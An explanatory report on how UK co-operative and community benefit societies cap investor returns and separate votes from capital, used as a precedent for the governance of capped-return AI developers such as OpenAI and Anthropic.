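# Capped shares and one member, one vote: UK industrial and provident societies as a precedent for capped-return AI developers

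## What an industrial and provident society is, and why it bears on AI companies

An industrial and provident society is a British form of business whose shareholders are its members. Each member normally has one vote, however many shares they hold. The shares earn limited interest, and a member who leaves normally gets back no more than the shares' face value. The name goes back to an Act of 1852. Since 1 August 2014, new societies in Great Britain have registered as either co-operative societies or community benefit societies.

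Industrial and provident societies are relevant to AI companies because OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, have both tried to stop their investors' interest in profit from determining how they develop AI. OpenAI did this partly by capping what investors could earn, but later removed the cap. British societies have raised money for generations under much tighter limits.

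### How a society differs from a company

To a supplier or a bank, a society looks much like an ordinary company. According to the Law Commission's *Review of the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* (2024), a consultation paper from the body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, registration has two main benefits. The society becomes a legal person separate from its members, so it can sign contracts and hold property in its own name. Its members also get limited liability. If a society that runs a shop fails owing £1 million, a member who paid £50 for shares loses only the £50. Companies get the same benefits by registering at Companies House, while societies register with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which also regulates banks and brokers.

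A society differs from a company in its purpose and in why people hold its shares. A company may pursue any lawful purpose, including making profits for shareholders who have never bought anything from it. Company law also calls those shareholders "members", but their membership involves only buying a share. People usually join a society because they want to use it or want it to exist.

A co-operative society does business mainly for the benefit of its members, who trade with it, work for it or supply it. The Co-op supermarkets are a familiar British example. A co-operative can reinvest its surplus or pay it out as a dividend in proportion to each member's purchases, not their shares. If a food co-operative pays 2 per cent on purchases, a member who holds £20 of shares and spends £3,000 a year gets £60, while a member who holds £200 of shares and spends £300 gets £6. The Law Commission describes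 such a payment as a price adjustment, in effect a refund of part of what the shopper paid. Any interest on the shares is separate and limited.

A community benefit society does business for the benefit of the community and may not distribute its profits to its members. A typical example is a village pub bought by the villagers. They buy shares to keep the pub open, and may receive limited interest and eventually get their money back. Non-members can drink there on the same terms as members, because the society cannot make its benefits depend on membership. A society can serve a particular community or the community at large. OpenAI's stated purpose, to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", is closer to that of a community benefit society than to that of a shoppers' co-operative.

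Some co-operatives also admit non-user investors, members who put in money but do not use the services, though these investors are marginal. The FCA's *Mutuals Registering Authority Report* (2025) classifies co-operatives by their members' main interest in them, with 86 per cent serving consumers or other users, 9 per cent producers and 3 per cent workers, and the rest mixed. Having investor members does not by itself make a co-operative mixed, because the FCA considers that they generally have little involvement in what it does. Most of the venture funds behind an AI company would count as non-user investors, though a cloud company that invests in a developer and also sells it computing power is harder to classify. Most of the co-operative record therefore concerns people who put modest sums into something they use, and their position differs considerably from an AI investor's.

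### From Rochdale to the 2014 Act

Parliament was suspicious of associations after the French Revolution. It banned some outright, and an Act of 1793 allowed "friendly" societies, which insured their members against sickness and old age, only if they made themselves known to the local justices. Co-operative trading had started earlier, among the weavers of Fenwick in Scotland, who signed a charter in 1761. But the model that others copied came from the Rochdale Equitable Pioneers Society, which began in Lancashire in 1844. Its members pooled their money so the society could buy food in bulk and sell it to them at affordable prices. The principles they agreed for running the business became the blueprint for the modern co-operative movement.

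In 1846 Parliament widened the friendly society rules to cover saving for food, tools or children's schooling. The Industrial and Provident Societies Act 1852 then let people who practised a trade or handicraft together form their own societies, and the 1862 Act gave these societies corporate status and limited liability. By 1893 the statutory definition covered societies carrying on any industry, business or trade.

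Today's dividing line between a society and a company dates from 1939, and it came out of a fraud scandal. Fraudsters known as share-pushers were selling company shares to the public and then either keeping the money without handing over the shares, or handing over shares in worthless companies that they had set up for the purpose. The losses ran to millions of pounds a year. The Prevention of Fraud (Investments) Act 1939 required dealers in shares to hold a licence, but exempted industrial and provident societies. That left an obvious gap, since a share-pusher could simply register a society. Parliament closed it with a new test for registration. A society now had to show one of two things: that it was a "bona fide co-operative", which excluded any society whose object was to make profits mainly to pay interest on invested money, or that it did business for the benefit of the community.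 (The 1939 wording also mentioned improving the living conditions of the working classes; Parliament dropped that phrase in 1965.)

The Act did not define a bona fide co-operative. According to an internal note, apparently from the Registry of Friendly Societies, which then kept the register, the phrase went in "as a last resort" after attempts at a definition had failed. The note also lists what the registry would look for. Members should benefit from using the society, not from the capital they invest. Membership should not be artificially limited to raise the value of members' stakes. Individuals should have one vote each, and the return on shares should be moderate.

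Parliament put the rules that restrain investors in a society into the registration test partly to keep swindlers out, so not all of them came from idealism. In return, societies were exempt from the licensing of share dealers, because their shares were poorly suited to speculation. The FCA notes that societies can still offer withdrawable shares (shares that the society itself repays and cancels) to the public under lighter rules on financial promotion than companies face. OpenAI and Anthropic restrained their investors through private arrangements and received no comparable privilege for doing so.

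Parliament approved the change of name in 2010, and the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 brought it into effect while consolidating the older statutes. The Act keeps the 1939 test, including the undefined phrase. The Law Commission has provisionally proposed a full definition to replace it. Its final report and a draft Bill are due in early 2027, according to Co-operatives UK's page *Law Commission*.

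### How large the sector is

Published totals for "co-operatives" vary widely, mostly because they count different things. A co-operative can be a company rather than a society, since a company may call itself a co-operative if it can show that it operates as one. Community benefit societies are on the same register as co-operative societies, but the FCA does not regard them as co-operatives.

*Co-operative and Mutual Economy 2025* (2025), from the national trade body Co-operatives UK, reports 7,391 co-operatives of all legal forms, with 16.6 million memberships. The Law Commission repeats a slightly older Co-operatives UK figure of around £40 billion a year for co-operatives' contribution to the economy, which seems to refer to their turnover.

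The FCA's *Mutual Societies Registration Function 2025/26* lists 8,384 societies registered under the 2014 Act at 31 March 2026. Of these, 863 had registered as co-operative societies and 1,792 as community benefit societies. The other 5,729, about two thirds, had registered before August 2014 and so began as industrial and provident societies. The FCA's 2025 report, which includes Northern Ireland, puts societies' memberships at 12.2 million, their assets at £223 billion and their yearly turnover at just under £56 billion. Co-operatives account for about 94 per cent of the memberships, or roughly 11.5 million, and 52 per cent of the turnover, or roughly £29 billion.

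A few large organisations dominate these totals. Retail societies have four fifths of the memberships, and housing societies, most of them housing associations, hold 89 per cent of the assets. The 282 community pubs in the FCA's figures own about £43 million in assets, or roughly £150,000 each. A society can evidently hold large assets, at least where the assets are houses and the income is rent, but the typical society is small and local.

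Co-operatives UK's *Co-operative and Mutual Economy report* (2026) gives a much larger annual income, £241.3 billion, and 70.4 million memberships, but for a sector that includes building societies, other mutuals and employee-owned firms. The 2025 edition gave an income of £179.2 billion. The two totals are probably not directly comparable, since *UK's co-op economy report shows sector generating £241bn annual income* (Hadfield, 2026) describes the growth as modest.

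### The problem AI companies face

A frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, has to pay for computing power and scarce staff long before a new model earns anything. Much of that money comes from outside investors. Investors in young technology companies expect many of them to fail and want the few that succeed to cover the losses, so they look for growth.

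Suppose such a company's testers find that a finished model can help an amateur break into a power company's computers. Holding the model back for six months to fix the fault would cost six months of sales. Some customers would switch to a rival permanently, and the company might have to sell its next batch of shares at a lower price. Investors bear these costs directly, while the danger falls mostly on people who own no shares in the company. If the investors also choose the directors, they can replace managers who wait too long, and managers who know this may not wait at all.

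*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, by the legal scholar Gad Weiss, examines the devices that OpenAI and Anthropic have used against this pressure. One is the capped return, a limit set in advance on the total an investor can receive from an investment. With a cap of ten times, an investor who puts in $1 million can receive at most $10 million, even if the stake would otherwise be worth $500 million. Weiss points out that traditional startup finance instead relies on the chance of an exceedingly high profit to attract capital and talented staff.

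Anthropic's legal form is another such device. It is a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. This form does not cap shareholders' returns or take away their votes. The British community interest company goes further, with limits on dividends and a lock on its assets. Weiss thinks that even the change to directors' duties is small, because directors of an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most US startups register, can already put safety first if they can plausibly present it as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them.

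OpenAI and Anthropic also moved formal power away from investors. OpenAI put its business under the control of a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic gave extensive control to a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Weiss compares these arrangements with the ordinary Silicon Valley startup and sets two conditions for recommending them as public policy. The arrangements must change what the company decides about safety, and they must not drive away so much capital and talent that the public loses more than it gains. Weiss thinks the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition. Industrial and provident societies offer a different comparison, because they have a long record of raising money from people who knew that their gains and votes were limited.

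That record bears on whether investors will accept a limit on their gains and, separately, whether they will put money into a business they cannot control. Societies normally impose both restraints together, which makes the two questions easy to confuse, but an AI company could impose one without the other. An investor whose return is capped can still use a majority of the votes to push for a hasty release, at least until the cap is reached. If an investor has no votes but also no cap, they have every reason to press for growth, and may have the means. Weiss stresses that formal control rights are not the only source of influence, because directors also have to consider whoever supplies the money or computing power their startup will soon need, whatever the voting rules are.

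## How a society limits what its investors can earn

A society limits its investors' earnings mainly by fixing the price of its shares. Members buy shares at face value and normally cash them in at the same price. The society pays limited interest on those shares, and any remaining earnings stay in the society or go to its users or community.

Suppose that a co-operative society lays cable in a rural district and sells broadband to its members. Ruth, one of its customers, invests £10,000.

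### Buying the shares

Ruth buys 10,000 shares in a society at £1 each. Even if the business does well, someone who joins five years later also pays £1 a share. The society can do this because it creates new shares for new members and cancels the shares of those who leave, so nobody has to buy an early member's shares. In a company, the number of shares tends to stay fixed, and early investors profit when later ones pay more for the same shares.

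The FCA's *Registration Function under the Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 Guide* (2024) lists the features that set society shares apart. These shares stay at par unless the society writes them down, and they give the holder no automatic right to part of the society's underlying value. If the broadband society builds up £5 million in reserves, Ruth's shares do not entitle her to any of it.

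Ruth's shares are withdrawable, and she cannot sell them to anyone else. All societies' shares were once like this. Parliament allowed transferable shares in 1862 and non-withdrawable ones in 1876, and each society now chooses in its rules which kinds to issue. Most still issue withdrawable shares.

Section 24 of the *Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014* limits a member to £100,000 of a society's withdrawable shares. The limit was £20,000 until 6 April 2014, according to the FCA's note on *The Industrial and Provident Societies (Increase in Shareholding Limit) Order 2014*. The Treasury can change the limit by order, but cannot set it below £5,000. Members that are themselves registered societies are exempt, as are local authorities that hold shares under certain housing powers.

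Co-operatives UK's *Community Shares Handbook* says the limit is meant to keep a society from depending on members who can afford to invest large amounts. It suggests that small societies also allow no individual to hold more than a tenth of the share capital. But the legal limit covers only withdrawable shares, so a wealthy backer can still hold any amount of transferable, non-withdrawable shares or lend the society money.

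### Interest while the member holds the shares

Interest is the only income Ruth can expect from the shares themselves. The society treats it as a cost of raising money and deducts it, as it would office rent, before calculating its profit. HMRC, the tax authority, accepts this treatment.

The main statutory limit is section 2(3) of the Act, which grew out of the 1939 share-pushing scandal. A business cannot be a co-operative society if its object is "making profits mainly for the payment of interest, dividends or bonuses" on money people have put into it. The section applies only to co-operatives, though the FCA expects much the same of community benefit societies.

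The FCA has added more precise tests. It treats them as indicators of whether a society still qualifies for registration, and applies them case by case:

- The society declares its maximum rate before the period in which it will pay the interest.
- That maximum is the lowest rate that will raise the necessary money from members who are committed to the society's objects.
- The society does not pay more than the declared maximum when profits turn out higher than expected.
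- If it cannot afford the declared rate, it pays less or nothing, and does not make up the difference later.

If the broadband society declares a maximum of 5 per cent, Ruth gets £500 in an ordinary year, and the same if profits treble. If storm repairs leave the society able to pay only 2 per cent, she gets £200 that year, and the society never makes up the other £300.

The second test is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance the lowest rate that members would accept. Co-operatives UK suggests comparing the proposed rate with what a commercial lender would charge for the same project. Members have far less security than a lender, so if they accept the lender's rate or less, they are evidently putting the society's purpose ahead of their own return.

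Co-operatives worry about high interest because it can change what the business is for. The broadband society might earn more by charging its members higher prices, or by selling to richer customers elsewhere instead of the remote farms it was set up to serve. The Law Commission considers this the central danger, and sees members' control partly as a protection against it. It also reports a warning from the International Cooperative Alliance, the world body for co-operatives, that returns above the market rate may attract speculators, and that paying such returns leaves less money for the business, which then needs still more outside capital. The opposing argument is that a higher return can bring in money to expand the service and reach more members.

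The FCA accepts that its interest tests do not suit shares held by a co-operative's non-user investors, so it looks instead for clear terms in the rules and safeguards that keep the users in control. In a co-operative AI developer, the FCA's guidance would therefore probably limit a venture fund's votes more than its return. The FCA makes no such exception for community benefit societies. It expects them to pay everyone the lowest sufficient rate, because their money must serve the community.

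Many societies set a maximum rate in their own rules. The Law Commission cites model rules, which new societies can adopt, that cap the rate at 5 per cent or 3 percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate, whichever is higher. With base rate at 4 per cent, the cap is 7 per cent. Co-operatives UK says the typical cap is slightly lower, at 2 points above base rate, though some model rules also allow 5 per cent if that is higher.

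Actual policies vary a good deal more than these formulas suggest. In 2015 the Community Shares Unit, which promotes this kind of fundraising, analysed 192 share offers that societies had published between 2009 and 2014. In 14 per cent of them, the society said it would never pay interest. In 10 per cent, it hoped to pay more than 7.5 per cent a year, and a few societies hoped to pay more than 10 per cent. Base rate was 0.5 per cent for nearly all of that period, so a society with the rule of 5 per cent or 3 points above base rate could have paid no more than 5 per cent. Societies that hoped to pay more than that must have had looser rules. The survey recorded what societies hoped to pay, and their members may have received less.

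The community interest company, the British company form with a limit on dividends, may distribute up to 35 per cent of its profits to shareholders. Its dividends can therefore rise with its profits, whereas the interest a society pays should not, under the FCA's tests.

### The member dividend

Ruth may also receive a member dividend based on her broadband bill, not on her £10,000. In a workers' co-operative the dividend can be based on wages, and in a farmers' co-operative on what each farm sells through the business. The FCA regards this way of sharing a surplus as a sign that a co-operative is genuine.

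No statute limits the size of the dividend. The board usually recommends a rate, and the members vote on it at the annual meeting. According to Co-operatives UK, members may accept higher prices during the year because they know some of the surplus will come back to them. A society can credit dividends and interest to a member's share account instead of paying cash. Co-operatives UK describes the resulting growth in the account as the closest a member comes to a capital gain.

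The limits therefore apply to what people earn by investing, but not to what they gain by trading. Similarly, if a cloud company held capped shares in an AI developer and also sold it computing power, the cap would not limit the profit the cloud company made on those sales.

### Getting the money back

After ten years, Ruth asks for her £10,000. The society's rules may require between a week's and a year's notice. If she had asked in the first few years, she might have got nothing, because most new societies suspend withdrawals for up to five years while they build up reserves.

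Before the society repays Ruth, the FCA expects it to have made a trading surplus at least as large as the repayment. Its directors should also believe that it can pay its debts on the day of the repayment and for the following year. The Law Commission agrees with the solvency check but not with the surplus requirement. A co-operative that makes no surplus may have charged its members the right prices, and it could still repay Ruth by using money from new members, drawing on reserves or borrowing. A society that owns equipment with a fixed life, such as wind turbines, may plan from the start to repay its members as the equipment wears out.

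The board can normally suspend withdrawals or pay only part of what members ask for. This protects creditors and allows the shares to count as capital in the society's accounts. If members could insist on repayment, accounting standards would require the society to record the shares as debt. Ruth can withdraw her money without needing a buyer or a sale of the whole business, but she has no guarantee of getting it when she wants.

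She may also get back less than she paid. Suppose members have put in £1 million and the society has lost £300,000 of it. If its rules allow, the society can write the shares down from £1 to 70p, and Ruth's stake falls to £7,000. If she withdraws her shares and the insolvent society is wound up within a year, section 124 of the Act leaves her liable for their value, as Co-operatives UK explains. The Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which protects bank deposits, will not cover her loss.

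### Ten years in a society and in a company

Suppose instead that the society pays Ruth 5 per cent simple interest every year, and the business becomes ten times as valuable over the ten years. She receives ten payments of £500 and then her original £10,000, for a total of £15,000. If she had left the interest in her share account to earn interest too, she would have about £16,300.

Her brother puts £10,000 into ordinary shares in a company that also becomes ten times as valuable. If the company pays no dividends and issues no new shares, and he sells at full value, he receives £100,000, a return of about 26 per cent a year. He ends up with £85,000 more than Ruth. The society keeps the extra value and can use it to extend the network or cut prices.

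Inflation widens the gap in one respect. The society repays the £10,000 Ruth put in, whatever has happened to prices, whereas her brother's shares would normally rise with prices. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, her £10,000 buys only what about £7,440 bought when she invested.

A cap of ten times the investment, the kind AI developers have used, would not have cost Ruth's brother anything, because it would have applied only once he had received £100,000. At £500 a year, Ruth would need 180 years to receive that much. Her limit applies to each year's interest, not to the total, so she can keep earning for as long as she leaves the money in.

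If both businesses had failed in the first year, Ruth and her brother would each have lost £10,000. Ruth bears a shareholder's risk of loss, but her possible gains are closer to a lender's. She therefore has good reason to care whether the society can pay its debts, but almost no financial reason to want it to grow tenfold.

### What gives each limit its force

Very little of this protection comes directly from statute.

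| Limit | Where it comes from | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A co-operative may not exist mainly to pay returns on invested money | Statute: section 2(3) | The registrar can refuse or cancel registration, but the section sets no maximum rate |
| A member may hold at most £100,000 of withdrawable shares | Statute: sections 24 and 25 | The Treasury can change the figure; loans and non-withdrawable shares fall outside it |
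| The rules must cover withdrawal, share transfers and the use of profits | Statute: section 14 | The society must address each subject but largely chooses the terms |
| Shares stay at par and carry no automatic claim on reserves | FCA guidance and the society's rules | The Act does not define a share |
| The society pays the lowest sufficient rate, declared in advance, with no increase for high profits and no catch-up | FCA guidance | Indicators of eligibility for registration, not requirements of the Act |
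| Interest may not exceed a stated figure, such as 5% or 3 points above base rate | The society's rules | Binding until the society changes the rule |
| The society repays shares only if it can also pay its debts | FCA guidance, often backed by the society's rules | The Law Commission doubts that the registrar can insist on it |
| Members must give notice, and the board can suspend withdrawals | The society's rules | Binding, and the power to suspend keeps the shares from counting as debt |
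| Surplus goes to members in proportion to trade | FCA guidance and the society's rules | For co-operatives only |

The £100,000 limit, the only sum Parliament has fixed here, applies to the size of a holding, not the return on it. The Act sets no percentage cap that would stop a society from paying a return of 12 per cent.

A society's own rules bind the society and every member as if each had signed and sealed them, under section 15 of the *Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014*. If the rules cap the return to investors at 5 per cent, the board cannot choose to pay 8 per cent. But members can amend the rules, and the FCA must register the amendment if satisfied that it is not contrary to the Act.

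The legal status of the FCA's guidance is uncertain. The Law Commission found nothing in the Act that requires a society to declare in advance the interest it will pay, to keep it unchanged when profits rise, or to forgo catch-up payments. In its view, these conditions may be financially sensible but have no legal force. However, the FCA, as registrar, decides whether a society qualifies as a co-operative, and it has wide discretion because the Act does not define the word. A society that ignored the guidance might have a good legal argument, but it would risk losing its registration.

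### Proposed changes

The Law Commission provisionally proposes to repeal section 2(3) and put a limit on interest into the Act itself. It criticises the section for describing only what a co-operative is not, and for leaving societies unsure how the registrar will judge their main purpose. The section also allows any rate of return, however unreasonable, so long as paying it is not the society's main purpose. Under the proposal, interest in both kinds of society would have to be reasonable and no higher than necessary to obtain the money. A society could pay interest on shares only if its officers thought it could also pay its debts over the following year.

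The first test alone would not be enough for a risky business. If a venture has a one-in-ten chance of success and investors lose everything otherwise, they need ten times their money back when it succeeds just to break even on average. That return could be "necessary" and still be enormous. The Commission saw this problem and added the second test, but it gives no figure for a reasonable rate. It suggests comparing the rate with the cost of commercial loans, and accepts that the answer will vary with economic conditions and the type of share. A frontier AI developer's prospects are far less certain than those of most bank borrowers, so its limit would depend almost entirely on how a registrar or court interpreted "reasonable".

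The new tests would also cover loans, which the FCA now treats as largely a commercial matter. Otherwise an investor could escape the limit by calling the investment a loan. The Law Commission would loosen the present guidance in other respects, because it sees no need for every society to declare its rate in advance or to keep interest entirely separate from profits.

In its response to the Law Commission, Co-operatives UK accepts the necessity test because it thinks the test permits market rates. It wants the Act to confirm that the necessary rate can be higher for outside investors than for members who share the society's purpose. It also says the £100,000 limit makes withdrawable shares useless for the larger investors some societies want. The Law Commission had suggested that such societies issue non-withdrawable shares and convert them into withdrawable ones later. Co-operatives UK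 replies that the converted shares would be subject to the same limit and that investors would find the plan too uncertain. It asks for societies to have a clear right to repay non-withdrawable shares when they choose.

Capital gains are more contentious. The FCA thinks a society should not normally be registered if there is a market in which members can sell their shares at a profit, because members and managers might start to run the business to raise the share price. The Law Commission does not think the Act should forbid such gains. It argues that a limit on interest will hold down the share price, that officers can refuse a transfer, and that a society can ban gains in its own rules. It cites Fonterra, the New Zealand dairy co-operative, whose members can make capital gains on their shares.

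The argument about price is sound as long as the other limits hold. If a £1 share pays at most 5p a year, a buyer who is content with a 4 per cent return will pay £1.25 for it. The seller gains 25p, and would gain no more if the business had grown tenfold. But buyers would pay more if they expected the society to raise its interest with its profits, or to share out its reserves one day. Co-operatives UK wants shares that investors can trade on an exchange without the board approving each sale, because some investors will not invest unless they can sell at a profit. It accepts that tradable shares need safeguards, including limits on investors' influence, and acknowledges that others in the movement oppose any capital gain.

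None of this has changed the law yet. The Law Commission's report was first expected in 2026 but has been delayed until early 2027. The Commission attributes the delay to "internal resourcing and scheduling", according to Co-operatives and Mutuals Wales' *The Law Commission update on their review*. The Treasury and other departments will decide whether to act on the report once it is published.

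## How one member, one vote separates control from capital

Ruth's £10,000 in the rural broadband society earns her limited interest and gives her one vote at the society's general meetings. A neighbour who put in £100 also has one vote, as does a member with £100,000, the most an individual may hold in withdrawable shares.

Suppose the society has 500 members. One has invested £100,000 and the other 499 have invested £100 each, so the large investor has supplied two thirds of the share capital. In a company with one vote for each £1 share, she would outvote all the others combined and could choose the directors herself. In the society she has one vote in 500, and if everyone votes, she needs 250 other members to vote with her to pass an ordinary motion.

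The FCA counts one member, one vote among the features that distinguish society shares from company shares. A society can take more money from an investor without giving up any formal control. The investor keeps some informal influence, because the board will probably listen carefully to someone who could ask to withdraw two thirds of the share capital.

### Where the rule comes from

The 2014 Act does not require equal votes. Section 14 requires a society to have rules on "the scale and right of voting" but does not specify their content. Rules giving one vote per share would satisfy section 14, though the registrar would almost certainly refuse to register the society.

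The one member, one vote requirement comes from the registrar's guidance. After the 1939 Act, the Registry of Friendly Societies told societies that members should share control equally, whatever their financial interest, and that "one man one vote" must therefore generally apply. The registry expected the same of societies that benefited the community. Its internal note allowed an exception for members that were themselves registered societies.

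The FCA now relies on the principles of the International Cooperative Alliance, which call for equal votes in "primary" co-operatives, the kind that individuals join. The FCA also expects equal votes in community benefit societies, but may accept another arrangement that helps a society serve its community. The Law Commission points out that a society has no right of appeal under the Act if the FCA decides that the society is not a genuine co-operative.

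In 2024 the Law Commission provisionally proposed adding a one member, one vote rule to the Act for both kinds of society. It thought "democratic control" was too vague a test to distinguish co-operatives from companies, since companies hold votes too. But it called this rule the "most vexing" part of its proposed definition, because societies' practices vary so much.

### Who gets more than one vote

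Some farm co-operatives require members to buy shares in proportion to the produce they supply, and allocate votes by shares. In the Law Commission's example, a farmer who supplies 1,000 litres of milk has ten times as many shares, and so ten times as many votes, as one who supplies 100 litres. This resembles a company's voting system, except that a farmer has to supply more milk to get more votes and cannot just invest more. Co-operatives UK therefore defends weighting votes by trade, but maintains that no legitimate British co-operative gives individuals votes in proportion to their investment.

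Co-operatives with several kinds of member sometimes give each kind a fixed block of votes. Co-operatives UK gives the example of a society with 10 workers and 200 service users. With one vote each, the workers would have less than 5 per cent of the total and could lose every vote about their own jobs. If each group has half the votes, one worker's vote counts as much as those of 20 users.

Federations, whose members are co-operatives, may weight votes by the size of each member society, which makes the influence of individual people more equal. If a society of 50,000 people and a society of 500 had one vote each, a person in the smaller society would have 100 times as much influence as a person in the larger one.

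Community benefit societies depart further from one member, one vote. According to Co-operatives UK, the FCA may register one that has handed control to a parent body, if the parent can show that it will run the society for the community. The Law Commission heard of charities that become "anchor" members with extra votes, and was told that one vote per member might be rare in community benefit societies. Many housing associations restrict who can join. The law firm Bates Wells, in its response to the *Law Commission Consultation on Co-operatives and Community Benefit Societies* (2024), wants a charity that funds an otherwise democratic society to be allowed to keep blocking rights on key issues. OpenAI's nonprofit parent is more like these anchor charities than an ordinary member of a co-operative.

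The Law Commission's proposal met considerable opposition. Legal academics called it "overly restrictive" in the University of Aberdeen's *Consultation Response Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014*. Four law firms worked together on an alternative test for registration, as Mills explains in *Law Commission Review*. Co-operatives UK supports their approach. Its version would allow one vote per member, weighted votes for different classes of member, or another fair system suited to the society's purpose, but not votes allocated by the size of a member's shareholding or loan.

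In January 2025 the Law Commission sent selected organisations a revised position. Under this position, one vote per member would be only a presumption for community benefit societies, and a society's rules could override it for a good reason, according to Anthony Collins' *Law Commission provides welcome news for housing providers*. The Commission accepted that outside interests might take over a society that had to admit anyone and give them a vote. Its position may still change before the final report, according to Social Housing's *Law Commission listens to sector over changes*.

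Equal voting is therefore normal in co-operatives but not universal. The firmer principle is that an individual cannot buy votes by investing more. In most exceptions to equal voting, extra votes depend on how much someone trades, what work they do or how many people they represent.

### Votes for people who only invest

Equal voting does not solve the problem of investors who do not use the co-operative's services. The co-operative may want their money, but these investors have little reason to care about low prices or good service.

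To keep users in control, the FCA expects a co-operative's rules to restrict these investors' votes and, in particular, to stop them from voting on conversion into a company. The investors may still elect one or more board representatives.

The Law Commission thinks restricting some members' votes is incompatible with one member, one vote. If a society can remove some members' votes on some subjects, it could in theory remove most members' votes on most subjects and leave a few in charge. The Commission considers equal votes safe where users outnumber investors, because the investors cannot form a majority alone. A society can borrow money if it does not want to give votes in return for it.

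In its reply, Co-operatives UK argues that equal voting is a right of the members who share the society's purpose, a group that excludes outside investors. It wants the Act to give each outside investor at most one vote, and to let societies issue investor shares with no vote. Investors could never vote on changing the society's registered purpose, making its protected capital available to shareholders or converting the society into a company. Societies could also keep investors' representatives in a minority on the board. Co-operatives UK does not ask for a statutory limit on investors' combined share of the votes, because it thinks one vote each would rarely bring them close to a majority except in the smallest societies.

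Both sides thus rely on users outnumbering investors, but the result of a vote depends on who takes part. At Southern Co-op, a regional retail society with about 300,000 members, 16,091 votes decided a merger with the Co-operative Group in 2026, Convenience Store reported. Turnout was about 5 per cent, even though the merger would end the society's independence. If users voted at the same rate in a society with 300 users and 20 investors, only 15 users would vote, and the investors could win if they all voted. Members of a small society may be keener to vote than Southern's, but investors with large sums at stake would probably be even keener.

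An investor could also gain votes by encouraging friendly people to join, or by investing through several companies that each become members. A board can guard against this by refusing membership applications. Because members have equal votes, a society has to monitor who joins, rather than mainly who buys shares as a company does.

The FCA's restrictions therefore seem safer for an AI developer, where a few funds might supply billions of pounds. Borrowing, the Law Commission's alternative, still leaves the lender some influence. The FCA accepts that a loan agreement may let the lender appoint a director, either from the start or if the society gets into financial trouble, so long as the members keep control.

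### What members decide and what they never see

In a typical society, the members elect a board, which appoints and supervises the executives who run the business. Some societies add a members' council between the members and the board.

The Co-operative Group, which runs the largest chain of Co-op food shops, put 11 motions to its members in May 2026. The Co-op Group's *Motions* (2026) shows which results the board had to follow:

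| Subject of the vote | Effect |
|---|---|
| Electing three directors | Binding |
| Reappointing the auditors and letting a board committee set their fee | Binding |
| Allowing up to £750,000 of political spending | Binding |
| Receiving the accounts and the social and environmental report | Advisory |
| Approving the report on directors' pay | Advisory |
| Three proposals from the members' council, including one for a basket of essential goods | Advisory |

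All 11 motions passed. The political spending motion had the most opposition, with 23 per cent voting against it. The council's three proposals each won more than 96 per cent of the vote, but the board could still decide how far to act on them.

Members can enter a decision late, as the Co-op Group's choice of a chief executive shows. Kate Allum became interim chief executive on 30 March 2026 (Harvey, 2026, *Meet ... Kate Allum, interim CEO, Co-op Group*). Members elected her as a director on 16 May, almost seven weeks after she started, with 94 per cent in favour. In August the chair, Debbie White, decided to leave the board (Harvey, 2026, *Debbie White steps down as chair of Co-op Group*), and members had no vote on her departure.

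Members never see most operational decisions, such as which supplier to use or how much to spend on computer security. After a cyberattack disrupted supplies in 2025, a speaker at the annual meeting asked whether the board would review the Group's ability to withstand another. White promised a "learning review", according to Co-operative News' *Highlights from the Co-op Group AGM in Manchester*.

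In an AI developer with the same structure, executives would normally decide whether a model was safe to release. Members might learn of a worrying test result only after the release, or never. They could replace directors at a later meeting, but not in time to stop the release.

Replacing directors can be harder in a society than in a company. Company shareholders have a statutory power to remove a director, whatever the company's articles say. Members of co-operatives depend on their own society's rules, though the law firm Wrigleys wants Parliament to give them the same statutory power.

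### The Co-operative Group and its bank

The most serious failure in a modern British co-operative, at the Co-operative Group, shows how members can hold formal control without effective oversight. The Group took its present form through mergers in 2000 and 2007, according to The Grocer. It owned the Co-operative Bank, which was a company rather than a society. In 2009 the bank merged with the Britannia Building Society and took on its loans, including many on commercial property.

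In June 2013 the bank disclosed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital, which absorbs losses on a bank's loans before depositors or other creditors lose money. The bank still had cash, but it had too little capital to cover the losses its regulator thought it might face.

An investor-owned bank might have sold new shares to its existing shareholders, but the Group's millions of members mostly held tiny shareholdings, had no prospect of a capital gain, and could not realistically supply £1.5 billion. Instead, investors who had lent money to the bank, including several hedge funds, exchanged that debt for most of its shares. The Group's stake fell from 100 per cent to 30 per cent by the end of 2013, and it later sold the rest. The Group lost £2.5 billion that year. Its members still controlled the Group through one member, one vote, but that rule could not keep the Group in control of a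 subsidiary that needed outside capital.

Sir Christopher Kelly's independent review of the bank, published in April 2014, traced much of the shortfall to the Britannia merger. It also criticised how the bank managed its capital, an expensive attempt to replace its computer systems, and weak oversight by the boards of the bank and the Group. The bank's former chairman had told a parliamentary committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when the true figure was about £47 billion.

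Lord Myners, a former City minister, examined the Group's governance in his *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (May 2014). Ordinary members then elected area committees, which chose regional boards, and the regional boards chose most of the Group's directors and cast most of the votes at general meetings. Myners found that this system promoted people who were good at winning internal elections but often lacked the experience to oversee a business of the Group's size. The board of about 20 people struggled to question executives on complicated financial matters.

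Myners recommended removing members' elected representatives from the board and making it a smaller body of executives and independent directors with substantial business experience. An elected council would hold the board to account, and individual members would gain direct votes at general meetings. Critics in the movement objected that his board would resemble a listed company's, and that a council without seats on the board could do little.

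The reforms approved in August 2014 were a compromise. Independent directors gained a majority on the board, but the Group kept three seats for directors nominated by members. It also created a council of 100 and gave individual members a direct vote at the annual meeting.

The Group's members did not have a direct vote on its affairs before 2014, although the crisis is sometimes blamed on one member, one vote. The failure is better evidence against choosing directors through several layers of internal elections without requiring relevant expertise. Investor-owned banks also failed in 2008, so replacing members with investors would not have guaranteed better supervision. The lesson for an AI developer is that an elected board offers little protection unless its directors understand the main risks well enough to challenge the executives, which includes being able to interpret a safety test.

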